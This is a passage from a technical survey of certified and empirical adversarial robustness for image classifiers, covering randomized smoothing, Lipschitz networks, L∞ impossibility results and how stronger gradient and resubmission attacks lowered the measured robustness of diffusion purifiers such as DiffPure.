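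For example, suppose 92% of the first votes are for σ = 0.5 and 97% of the second votes are for "cat". Ignoring sampling error, R_σ is 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.92) = 1.41 and R_c is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.97) = 0.94, so the final radius is 0.94. If only 75% of the first votes were for σ = 0.5, R_σ would be 0.67, and the final radius would also be 0.67, even if more than 97% of the second votes were for "cat".

The first stage uses noise at least as strong as any it can choose for the second, so that it doesn't limit the radius more than the second stage does. Sharing the failure probability between the stages barely reduces the radius. In one example with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 votes, the radius fell from 2.290 to 2.288.

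Sun and colleagues trained the network that chooses the noise level by first measuring each training image's certified radius at every candidate level, using only 100 votes. They then trained it to favour levels with larger radii, with little penalty for a choice that was nearly as good as the best. They also trained it to give the same answer on different noisy copies of an image, since otherwise R_σ would be small.

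On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing certified 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% more images in relative terms than multi-scale smoothing at budgets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The first two gains amount to about six percentage points each. On ImageNet, the relative gains were 8.6% at 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5, but at 2.0 dual smoothing certified 17.0% of images and multi-scale smoothing certified 25.2%.

A comparison with fixed noise levels on CIFAR-10 is less flattering.

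| Budget | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | Multi-scale | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 73.5% | 48.0% | 76.5% | 70.5% |
| 0.5 | 49.5% | 32.2% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.2% | 25.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| 1.25 | 19.5% | 14.5% | 16.0% | 17.8% |
| 1.75 | 0% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 6.7% |

A fixed σ of 0.5 beats dual smoothing at every budget in the table up to 1.25, even though the dual system had a fine-tuned classifier and the fixed one did not. The same is true on ImageNet up to a budget of 1.5. Dual smoothing is useful because one system covers the whole range of budgets. It certifies some images at 2.0, where σ = 0.5 can certify none, and its clean accuracy is much higher than with σ = 1.0. A defender with one known budget would do better to tune a single noise level.

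A perfect choice of σ, made with complete certainty, could never do worse than a fixed level for the same classifier. The real system loses accuracy when it chooses badly and loses radius when its first vote is close. The proof allows a different classifier at each noise level, which leaves room for improvement. Sun and colleagues tried this with pairs of specialised classifiers for σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0, and stronger specialists made the combined system stronger.

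Certification with 10,000 votes took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, about 60% longer than the 14.1 seconds for a fixed noise level. Multi-scale smoothing took 20.2 seconds on average and up to 42 seconds for images that needed all three levels. Training took much more computation. For ImageNet, just measuring the radii of the training images used 128 graphics processors for 42 hours.

### Discarding noisy copies

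Some noisy copies are useless because they lie outside the range of possible inputs or because the classifier is unsure what they show. Discarding them and counting only the remaining votes usually raises the winner's share. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, examine when the radius formula still holds after such filtering.

Discarding some noisy copies doesn't, in general, certify a larger budget. Suppose a system discards nine of every ten noisy copies and labels 90% of the rest "cat". The chance that a noisy copy is both kept and labelled "cat" is only 9%. Cohen's theorem limits how fast this 9% can change when an attacker perturbs the image, but not how fast the 90% can change, because the share of copies the system keeps can change too.

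A one-dimensional example with σ = 1 shows the error. The system discards noisy copies between −1 and 1, where the classifier has low confidence, and labels everything below −1 "A" and everything above 1 "B". At an input of −0.1, 57.6% of the remaining votes are for A, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the label changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

The formula remains valid if the set of copies to keep is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. The range of valid pixel values is one such set, so a defender who knows that every real image lies in this range could draw only noise that keeps the copies within it and still use the full σ in the formula. This noise is weaker than ordinary Gaussian noise, so the classifier might do better on it, although diffusion purifiers are trained on ordinary Gaussian noise.

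Khilji and colleagues offer two valid certificates for filters that aren't convex. One counts the discarded copies in the total, so the 90% in the first example goes back to 9%, and compares the winner's share of that total with the runner-up's. This certificate gives exactly the right radius, 0.1, in the one-dimensional example. The other uses the winner's share of the kept copies, but requires a proof that filtering never makes the noise more spread out.

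Neither certificate made filtering worthwhile in their experiments. They tested a specially designed filter on the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set in the style of CIFAR-10. At a budget of 0.5, the certificate based on spread covered 381 images and the one based on the total covered none, while ordinary smoothing without a filter covered 529. They also tested an existing system that discards copies on which the classifier is less than 90% confident. Its published method puts the filtered share into the usual formula, which gave a certified accuracy of 60.1% on CIFAR-10 at 0.5. The valid figure was 32.0%, compared with 39.2% without the filter. In a set of 128 images, they confirmed 12 cases where the label changed inside the radius given by the published method.

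A purified classifier should repair noisy copies rather than reject them. Purification happens after the noise is added and uses the same procedure for every image, so the ordinary certificate applies. If the system then drops the copies that the purifier failed to clean, it needs one of the other certificates.

### Certificates without noise

Another family of certificates bounds how fast the classifier's output can change. Suppose a classifier with two labels computes a score f(x) and answers according to its sign. If the score changes by at most K per unit of L2 distance (K is called a Lipschitz constant), no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/K can change the answer. The certificate needs only one run of the network and has no failure probability.

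A small K is hard to find for a deep network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K, but the product grows quickly with depth even if each constant is only slightly above 1. If each of 20 layers can stretch distances by 10%, K is 6.7, and the certified radius is less than a sixth of what it would be with K = 1. Researchers therefore build networks from layers that can't stretch distances at all.

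*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) is the largest network of this kind so far. It is built mainly from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Earlier networks had to reconstruct such matrices from other parameters at every training step, which was slow. LipNeXt updates the matrices directly in small rotations and corrects the accumulated rounding errors once per pass through the training data. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, it shifts some of its internal channels by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution that treats each channel separately and preserves all distances can only shift each channel and possibly flip its sign.

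With these changes, they trained networks with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet at a budget of 1.0, the largest had a certified accuracy of 22.4% and a clean accuracy of 41.0%. The previous best network of this kind had certified 14.2%. DiffSmooth certifies 63.2% at the same budget, so smoothing is still far ahead. The gap is narrower on CIFAR-10. With extra training images from a diffusion model, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters had a clean accuracy of 92.7% and certified 81.7% of images at 36/255 (0.14), 68.6% at 72/255 (0.28) and 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42). DiffSmooth certified 65.6% at 0.5. Certified accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so DiffSmooth certifies at least 65.6% at 0.42 and is ahead there too. The published figures don't show which is better at the two smaller budgets.

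Hu and colleagues make two objections to smoothing. The first is that its certificates can be wrong. The usual failure probability is 0.1%, which they consider unacceptable where security is critical, and they add that lowering it takes many more votes. A defender can't reduce the probability to zero, but can make it negligible more easily than this suggests. If all the votes agree, tripling their number cuts the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion without reducing the radius. With 100,000 votes of which 99% agree, the same improvement takes no extra votes and shrinks the radius only from 2.29σ to 2.26σ.

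Their second objection, about the computation smoothing requires, is harder to answer. Smoothing needs thousands or tens of thousands of runs per image, whereas LipNeXt needs one. Most smoothing papers therefore test at most 1,000 images. At DiffSmooth's 776 seconds per image, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take one graphics processor about 15 months.

Purification is hard to combine with this kind of certificate. Putting a purifier before LipNeXt would multiply K by the purifier's Lipschitz constant, and diffusion models aren't designed to keep that constant small.

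### Certified accuracy at matched budgets

The table below compares the strongest results from these approaches at the same L2 budgets. Each smoothing figure uses the best noise level for that budget, so a row may combine several systems. The CIFAR-10 results for DiffSmooth and for worst-case noise training come from 500 images, so their margin of error is about four points. The ImageNet results for noise training come from 100 images, with a margin of up to ten points, so they don't show whether it or DiffSmooth is more accurate. Parameter counts include the purifier. "At most" marks a LipNeXt figure from a smaller budget, which is an upper limit on its accuracy at this budget.

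| Dataset | System | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 2.0 | Parameters | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion classifier (Chen and colleagues) | over 70% | – | – | one diffusion model | none |
| CIFAR-10 | DiffSmooth (Zhang and colleagues) | 65.6% | 43.6% | 21.6% | about 52 million | unlabelled images |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-case noise training (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 62.8% | 46.6% | 27.2% | about 52 million | none |
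| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | at most 55.8% | – | – | 512 million | synthetic images |
| ImageNet | DiffSmooth (Zhang and colleagues) | 77.2% | 63.2% | 37.6% | about 860 million | ImageNet-22K, a larger image collection |
| ImageNet | Worst-case noise training (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 64% | 40% | about 640 million | pretrained classifier |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | at most 41.2% | 22.4% | – | 2 billion | none |

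## Why is an L∞ guarantee so much harder to get than an L2 one?

An L∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to ε. Each change is tiny, but an image has thousands of values, so together the changes can move it a long way in Euclidean distance. Randomised smoothing guarantees robustness within a Euclidean radius, and that radius must be large enough to cover this distance to give an L∞ guarantee.

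### Fitting a cube inside a ball

Suppose no entry of a perturbation δ is larger than ε. If the image has d values, then

‖δ‖₂² = δ₁² + … + δ_d² ≤ dε²,

so the L2 norm of δ is at most ε√d. It reaches that limit when every entry is either ε or −ε. In geometric terms, the L∞ ball is a cube, and its corners are √d times as far from the centre as the middle of each face. An L2 certificate of radius R covers the whole cube if it covers the corners, which gives an L∞ certificate of

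R/√d.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Values per image (d) | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √d | 55.4 | 388 |
| L∞ radius from an L2 radius of 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| L2 radius needed for 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| L2 radius needed for 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.04 |
| L2 radius needed for 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.09 |
| L2 radius needed for 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |

On ImageNet, an L2 radius of 0.5 gives an L∞ radius of a third of a grey level. Image files store whole grey levels, so any change to a file exceeds that L∞ radius. The L2 certificate is still useful because it also covers larger changes to a few pixels.

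The usual L∞ budgets require much larger L2 radii, 1.74 for 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 6.09 for 4/255 on ImageNet. With 10,000 votes, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 3.2 times the noise level σ, so the ImageNet budget requires a σ of at least 1.9, almost twice the difference between black and white. At σ = 1.0, the highest noise level that Carlini and colleagues used, certifying 4/255 would take about 12 billion votes per image, all for the right label.

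The conversion can greatly understate the true L∞ radius. The earlier two-pixel classifier, with weights of 3 and −4, had an L2 radius of 0.12 and an L∞ radius of 0.086. Converting the L2 radius gives 0.12/√2, or 0.085, which is close to the true L∞ radius. But if the weights were 5 and 0, the L2 and L∞ radii would both be 0.12, because only one pixel would matter, and the conversion would still give 0.085. In an image with d values, if a classifier relied on just one of them, the converted radius could be too small by a factor of √d.

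Smoothing can't avoid this loss, because its guarantee doesn't take into account which pixels the base classifier relies on. The guarantee has to cover the worst case, a flat boundary that faces a corner of the cube, where the conversion is exact.

### Would a different kind of noise help?

Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, which suits the round L2 ball. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise might suit other norms, and this was true for L1. For L∞, however, three papers from 2020 show that no other noise does much better than Gaussian noise.

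Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) give the simplest proof in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. They assume that each of the d values in the image receives independent noise from the same symmetric, continuous distribution, with standard deviation σ. The sum of this noise over all d values, S, has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel.

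Suppose a base classifier adds up all the values in an image and labels the image "cat" if the total is below a threshold. The threshold is s above the total for x, with s chosen so that a share p_A of the noisy copies stay below it. If the attacker raises each of the d values by ε, the total rises by εd. Once εd is larger than s, most noisy copies are above the threshold and the label changes. No valid L∞ certificate for this p_A can therefore be larger than s/d.

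Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, gives a limit on s. For symmetric noise, the chance that S exceeds s is at most dσ²/(2s²). That chance is 1 − p_A, so s is at most σ√(d/(2(1 − p_A))), and dividing by d gives

ε ≤ σ / √(2d(1 − p_A)).

Summed over an image's d input values, the attacker's changes grow in proportion to d, but the noise grows only in proportion to √d. With σ = 0.25 and 99% of the votes for the top class, Gaussian noise certifies an L∞ radius of 2.7/255 on CIFAR-10, and no other noise of this kind can certify more than 8.1/255. On ImageNet, the figures are 0.38/255 and 1.2/255.

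Chebyshev's inequality is loose when p_A is close to 1. Kumar and colleagues prove a tighter limit for a family of distributions that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. When p_A is 99.99%, no distribution in this family can give a radius more than 3.3 times the Gaussian one.

Noise drawn uniformly from a cube gives a far worse L∞ guarantee, even though the cube has the same shape as an L∞ ball. The certified L∞ radius is always below 2√3σ/d, however many votes agree. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, that is less than a tenth of a grey level. If an attacker shifts every value by one grey level, the old and new cubes of noise share only about a millionth of their volume, so the votes in one cube provide almost no information about the votes in the other.

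The limit still depends on p_A, so a different shape of noise could help if classifiers were more accurate under it. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on several shapes. For a given σ, the shape made almost no difference to the vote share.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) drop the assumption that the noise is independent across pixels and consider any noise distribution that protects every base classifier whenever the winning label leads by some fixed margin. For L∞, they prove that the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixel values. This is because a d-dimensional cube has at least d/2 mutually perpendicular long diagonals, and the noise has to be spread widely along all of them.

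The constants in this proof are loose. For a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and a lead of 50 percentage points, the proof requires noise with an average standard deviation of only about 0.3, while Gaussian noise would need 9.0. The result is therefore more useful for understanding how the noise must grow with image size than for estimating how much a particular image needs.

The broadest result is in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020), which lets the noise vary in any way from one input to the next. Its weak accuracy condition requires that, for any two images far enough apart, at least one base classifier can still distinguish them after noise is added. Without this condition, a defender could add so much noise to every image that the system would be perfectly stable but useless. Under these assumptions, the L∞ radius must shrink at least as fast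 as 1/√d. Gaussian noise achieves that rate, so other noise can improve on it by at most a constant factor.

Yang and colleagues prove this for two labels. The result also applies to the usual certificates for many labels, because these use only the top two labels and bound the change in each one's share separately.

### What the impossibility results leave open

All three results concern certificates that use only the vote shares and must hold for every base classifier with those shares. The worst case in the proof, a classifier that adds up pixel values, is very different from a diffusion model followed by an image classifier. A real purified classifier may withstand every attack at 8/255 on a given image even when its vote shares aren't enough to prove it.

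A better purifier is still subject to the limit because it counts as part of the base classifier. It can raise p_A, but the resulting L2 radius is still divided by √d. To do better, the defender has to use a certificate that takes in more information about the base classifier, or change what the noise is added to.

*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) reports much theory about this problem but few attempts to solve it.

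### Sampling the votes twice

A second vote with different noise can provide more information about the base classifier. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this vote to rule out some of the worst cases. Suppose 90% of ordinary noisy copies get the right label, and so do all the copies close to the image. The mistakes must then be far away, so the boundary can't be a flat one that passes near the image.

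In the best case, this removes the √d. The proof uses a modified Gaussian noise that puts more copies near the image, and assumes that the base classifier makes no mistakes on the nearer part of the ordinary Gaussian noise. For large enough images, the L2 radius is then at least 0.02σ√d, which converts to an L∞ radius of 0.02σ whatever the size of the image. At σ = 1.0, that is 5.1/255.

No finite number of votes can show that a classifier makes no mistakes, however. In simulations, Li and colleagues found that the uncertainty from sampling quickly cancels most of the growth with √d. The gains on real classifiers are small. These are their results for CIFAR-10 with 100,000 votes in total, using the best of three training methods for each budget:

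| L2 budget | As an L∞ budget | Ordinary certificate | Double sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 34.2% | 35.9% |
| 1.75 | 8.05/255 | 17.0% | 18.7% |

Both columns use the modified noise. Ordinary Gaussian noise with strong training does about as well or slightly better, even without a second vote. Li and colleagues think the method could gain more from training designed for it. The method roughly doubled the radius for an ImageNet classifier trained on ordinary Gaussian noise, but from a lower starting point.

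### Smoothing a smaller image

The conversion factor depends on the number of values that receive noise, so a defender could lower it by shrinking the image before adding noise. If an attacker changes each pixel by at most ε, the average of a block of pixels also changes by at most ε. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels shrinks an ImageNet image to 32 by 32 pixels and lowers the conversion factor from 388 to 55. An L2 radius of 0.5 on the small image then guarantees an L∞ radius of 2.3/255 on the original, instead of 0.33/255.

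The averaging has to come before the noise is added. A diffusion purifier works on the image after the noise has been added at full size, so it can't reduce the factor itself.

Shrinking also loses detail. The classifier now has to tell 1,000 classes apart in images the size of CIFAR-10's, with just as much noise in each pixel. In principle, a full-size classifier could do the same averaging itself. Noise of 1.9 on the large image becomes 0.27 on the small one, so the level required for 4/255 on ImageNet is less prohibitive than it seems, though nearly every vote would still have to be right.

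How much higher resolution helps depends on the task. Kumar and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 images at 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels with noise of σ = 0.12. Classifiers were so much more accurate under noise at higher resolutions that the certified radius grew, even for norms beyond L2. But from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, at σ = 0.25, the typical L2 radius hardly changed, and the L∞ radius shrank by almost the full factor of seven. People use high-resolution images for harder tasks, which need the extra detail.

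Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, keep all the pixels but split them between two smaller images, each with its own classifier. (Sun and colleagues later gave the same name to their unrelated method of choosing a noise level.) If p₁ and p₂ are the winning label's vote shares on the two halves, the L2 radius for the whole image is

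(σ/√2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

When both shares equal the share on the full image, this radius is √2 times the ordinary one. That gain doesn't grow with d, so the L∞ radius still shrinks as 1/√d. The gain also requires half the pixels to be as easy to classify through the same noise as all of them. If neighbouring pixels carried identical information, halving their number would reduce the tolerable noise by a factor of √2 and cancel the gain.

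Xia and colleagues also say that the L2 radius of ordinary smoothing shrinks with 1/√d. This holds if the total noise stays fixed, so that each pixel gets less in a larger image. If the noise per pixel, σ, stays fixed instead, as in the certificates for purifiers, the L2 formula does not depend on d.

### Splitting the noise over two stages

Many pixels have no bearing on the label. In Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, the defender uses part of the noise to find out which pixels matter and the rest to classify them:

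1. Add noise of standard deviation σ₁ to the image, and have a network predict a mask from the result, with a weight w between 0 and 1 for each value.
2. Multiply the original image by the mask.
3. Add noise of standard deviation σ₂‖w‖₂/√d to the masked image.
4. Combine the two noisy images and classify the result.

The second stage uses the original image again, which the ordinary proof does not allow. The certificate is still valid because it accounts for both uses. Results from differential privacy show that two such stages, with noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, together reveal as much about the image as a single stage with noise level σ, where 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². The L∞ radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d, as before.

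The mask reduces the noise needed for that radius. An L∞ attacker can change the masked image by an L2 distance of at most ε‖w‖₂, so the fewer pixels the mask keeps, the less noise the second stage needs. Splitting σ = 0.5 equally between the two stages makes σ₁ and σ₂ both 0.71. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels, the second stage's noise falls to 0.35. An L2 attacker could put the whole perturbation into the pixels that the mask keeps, so masking doesn't reduce the noise needed for an L2 guarantee.

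The gains are large when most of the image is irrelevant. In one test, the classifier had to tell whether the mouth was open in photographs of faces, cropped so that the mouth could be almost anywhere in the image. At an L∞ budget of 0.004, or about one grey level, certified accuracy rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. At 0.008, with stronger noise, it rose from 21.3% to 49.3%.

In ordinary classification, there is less to discard. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.005 (1.3/255) rose from 21.7% to 23.1%. On standard CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5, clean accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 63.6% for ordinary smoothing and 64.8% for a fixed mask that ignored the input. Certification took about twice as long.

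Lyu and colleagues suggest that their proof could be extended to cover purifiers that use the submitted image more than once, but they didn't test this.

### Certificates built for L∞

Deterministic methods can work with the cube directly. The simplest starts with the range of values each pixel can take, from x − ε to x + ε, and calculates the range each unit can take, layer by layer, up to the output. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no attack within the budget can succeed. The method uses the network's weights, so it doesn't have to allow for every possible classifier.

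The ranges widen from layer to layer because the calculation ignores that units depend on the same pixels and can't all take their extreme values together. Networks therefore have to be small or specially trained, and they lose clean accuracy. Blum and colleagues compared methods at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The best method without smoothing certified 54.0% of images with 72.0% clean accuracy, while their own smoothed classifier certified 62.6% with 78.8% clean accuracy, even after the division by √d.

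Diffusion purifiers are much deeper than the five-layer verified network on RobustBench, which makes this kind of bound hard to apply to them.

### Certified accuracy at 2/255 and 8/255

The strongest L2 certificates on CIFAR-10 can be converted in the same way. An L2 radius of 0.5 is slightly larger than an L∞ budget of 2/255 requires, and a radius of 2.0 is larger than 8/255 requires, so certified accuracy at each L2 radius is a lower bound on certified accuracy at the corresponding L∞ budget.

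| System | Year | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing without a purifier (Blum and colleagues) | 2020 | 62.6% | – |
| Double sampling (Li and colleagues) | 2022 | at least 55.5% | at least 18.7% |
| DiffSmooth (Zhang and colleagues) | 2023 | at least 65.6% | at least 21.6% |
| Diffusion classifier (Chen and colleagues) | 2024 | over 70% | – |
| Worst-case noise training (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 2025 | at least 62.8% | at least 27.2% |
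| Five-layer verified network | – | at most 44.7% | 32.2% |

In 2020, Blum and colleagues doubted that smoothing could easily reach 70% at 2/255. The diffusion classifier has since reached that level. At 8/255 the purified systems are far weaker, and it is unclear from the figures whether the best of them has overtaken the small verified network.

These systems add much more noise than a purifier normally does. At a typical CIFAR-10 setting, DiffPure's noise is equivalent to a σ of about 0.17 on pixels from 0 to 1. If a defender took a majority vote over 100,000 noisy copies at that level and every copy got the right label, the L∞ certificate would reach only about 3/255. DiffPure's robust accuracy is normally reported at 8/255.

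The gap is wider on ImageNet. At σ = 1.0 with 10,000 votes, the largest possible L∞ radius is 2.1/255, so a smoothed purifier would certify no images at the standard budget of 4/255, however well it cleaned them. Claims that a diffusion purifier is robust at that budget are therefore based on attacks that failed.

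## How well do purifiers hold up within the budget when there is no guarantee?

DiffPure's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255 has fallen from 71% to below 20% since 2022. The method hardly changed in that time, so the drop came from better attacks and, in some studies, a stricter rule for when an image counts as robust.

### DiffPure's record on CIFAR-10

The tests used two classifiers, the 28-layer WideResNet-28-10 and the 70-layer WideResNet-70-16. Most tests purified the finished adversarial image once and checked the label. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) purified each image ten times. They counted it as robust if all ten labels were right or, under a more lenient standard, if the majority vote was right.

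| Test of DiffPure | Classifier | Attack | Rule for counting an image as robust | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 28 layers | AutoAttack, approximate gradients | one purification succeeds | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | 28 layers | PGD, better approximation | one purification succeeds | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | 70 layers | PGD, full gradients | one purification succeeds | 45.83% |
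| Kassis and colleagues | 28 layers | PGD, full gradients | all of 20 succeed | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 70 layers | AutoAttack, full gradients | all of ten succeed | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 70 layers | AutoAttack, full gradients | majority of ten succeeds | 39.45% |

Lee and Kim showed that DiffPure's measured robust accuracy depends heavily on how the attack computes gradients. Under PGD with an L∞ budget, it was 74.38% with Nie and colleagues' method and 46.84% with Lee and Kim's. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD, leaving 63.60% even with Lee and Kim's gradients. At an L2 budget of 0.5, which allows much shorter perturbations than the L∞ budget, DiffPure's robust accuracy under PGD was 79.45%.

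Other teams got similar results when they purified each image once. *ADBM* reports 45.83% for the larger classifier, compared with 51.13% under Lee and Kim's attack. Doubling the number of attack steps, or the number of random runs used to compute each gradient, changed the result by less than a percentage point. Kassis and colleagues got 48.05% with only ten attack steps. They present this as a drop from the 62.11% in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), but that paper reports 62.11% for a version of DiffPure with extra training against attacks and 55.96% for ordinary DiffPure.

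### Why the first figures were too high

With a purifier in front of the classifier, the submitted image affects the loss through every denoising step, about 100 of them for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Standard backpropagation computes the gradient by storing intermediate results from every step, which can take more memory than a GPU has.

Early attacks therefore took shortcuts. One common shortcut, BPDA, computes the gradient as if the purifier returned the image unchanged. DiffPure keeps about 81% robust accuracy against it. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. This is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate. Lee and Kim directly computed the gradient of a substitute purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. Later attacks store only the image at each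 step and recompute the rest as needed. This should give the exact gradient, but Kassis and colleagues found mistakes in all the earlier implementations. In some, for example, rounding made the forward and gradient calculations use slightly different time steps.

Such mistakes can make a weak defence look excellent. MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the submitted image only to steer the denoising, had a reported robust accuracy of 92.67%. The original attack's gradients left out this steering, the only way the input can affect the output. When Kassis and colleagues included it, a majority vote over 128 purifications classified only 25.78% of images correctly. The robust accuracy of GDMP, which also steers towards the submitted image, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% in Lee and Kim's tests.

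The purifier's randomness causes a separate problem because each run draws new noise, which changes the gradient. Attackers therefore average the gradients of many runs, a method called expectation over transformation, but the average is unreliable with too few runs. In Liu and colleagues' tests with the smaller classifier, averaging ten runs instead of one lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 69.04% to 55.96%. Averaging twenty runs and taking ten times as many attack steps lowered it to 48.93%.

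Kassis and colleagues also call it statistically invalid to judge each image by one random purification. They are right about a single image, where the result may be luck, but over several hundred images the luck mostly averages out. The average is then a fair estimate of how often an attacked image survives one purification, but it doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A robust accuracy of 47% could mean that 53% of the images always fail, or that every image fails 53% of the time. An attacker with ten tries would break 53% of the images in the first case and practically all of them in the second.

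### When the attacker tries again

Resubmission means submitting the same image again. It works against a randomized purifier because each attempt draws new noise, and the attacker needs only one purification to fail. If each purification fails with probability q, at least one of n purifications fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance that one purification fails | Chance that at least one of ten fails | Chance that at least six of ten fail |
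|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | practically zero |
| 10% | 65% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 97% | 4.7% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 63% |

According to Kassis and colleagues, the any-of-ten rule comes from DiffHammer, an earlier attack on purifiers. Its designers were thinking of systems such as logins, which block a user after several failed attempts. A spam filter that keeps no record of past messages would let an attacker try indefinitely.

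A majority vote is a natural defence against resubmission. As the last column shows, it protects an image well if most purifications succeed, but can make matters slightly worse if most fail. In Kassis and colleagues' tests, voting raised robust accuracy from 17.19% to 39.45% for DiffPure and from 7.03% to 16.8% for GDMP. DiffPure's clean accuracy was 91.02%.

The 17.19% comes from a stricter test than "any of ten" suggests. The attack ran for up to 100 steps, checked ten purifications at each step and stopped at the first failure, so an image that survived may have passed about 1,000 purifications. A purifier that failed by chance on 1% of runs would almost certainly fail at least once in that many, even if the perturbations had no effect. Under this rule, even the weak BPDA attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 32.81%, although the same kind of attack leaves it at about 81% when each image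 is purified once. Much of the fall to 17.19% therefore comes from the stricter rule.

The majority vote separates strong attacks from weak ones better. The majority label was correct for 72.27% of images under BPDA and 39.45% under full gradients. Kassis and colleagues also repaired the gradients of two specialised attacks, DiffHammer and DiffAttack, and found that neither clearly beat the standard attack against the vote. DiffHammer did lower accuracy to 10.16% under the any-of-ten rule. Kassis and colleagues attribute small differences in this range to chance, but the gap from 17.19% is 18 of their 256 test images. One successful attack is enough to show that an image is not robust, so 10.16% is the better estimate under that rule.

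On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, they purified each of 256 images eight times.

| DiffPure on ImageNet | Clean accuracy with a vote | All of eight succeed | Majority of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | 77.02% | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| DeiT-S, a small vision transformer | 77.34% | 21.09% | 32.81% |

Attacks on images of this size take a lot of computation, so there is a particular risk of testing purifiers with weak attacks. When Liu and colleagues strengthened their attack on another diffusion purifier for ImageNet, its robust accuracy fell from 46.92% to 35.31%. The stronger test took about seven days on eight graphics processors for 1,024 images. They suggest that this much computation also burdens attackers, but it averages about 80 minutes per image on one processor, which is manageable for someone who needs to get only one image past the system.

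A deterministic classifier doesn't have the resubmission problem. The five-layer verified network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, however many times the attacker tries. That is well above DiffPure's 17.19%, although the network is much less accurate on clean images. DiffPure may be more robust than the network when it uses a vote, but its 39.45% is only an upper estimate.

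### Why a majority vote is not a certificate

Voting over purified copies follows the same procedure as denoised smoothing. DiffPure's purifier takes only the noisy copy as input, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to the vote. But with ten votes at DiffPure's noise level, the theorem gives almost no guarantee.

At the usual failure probability of 0.1%, ten unanimous votes show only that the winning label's true share is at least 50.1%. With DiffPure's σ of about 0.17, the certified L2 radius would be about 0.0005. Covering an L∞ budget of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74, which would take more than 10²⁴ unanimous votes to certify.

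The best smoothed purifiers, which use much heavier noise and far more votes, certify at least 27.2% of CIFAR-10 images at this budget. Kassis and colleagues think certification takes too much computation and its radii are too small for realistic threats, so they chose the vote as a practical alternative that needs little sampling. But a better attack could lower their 39.45%, and their own perceptual attack, which has no norm budget, brings it close to zero.

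### Where the robustness comes from

The DiffPure paper explains the method as moving attacked images back towards natural ones. Researchers have since proposed two other explanations, one based on the purifier's randomness and the other on its tendency to bring neighbouring images closer together.

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested whether purification restores the original image. On CIFAR-10, purification moved attacked images further from the originals, increasing the average L2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The same pattern held for other attacks, other purification methods and ImageNet.

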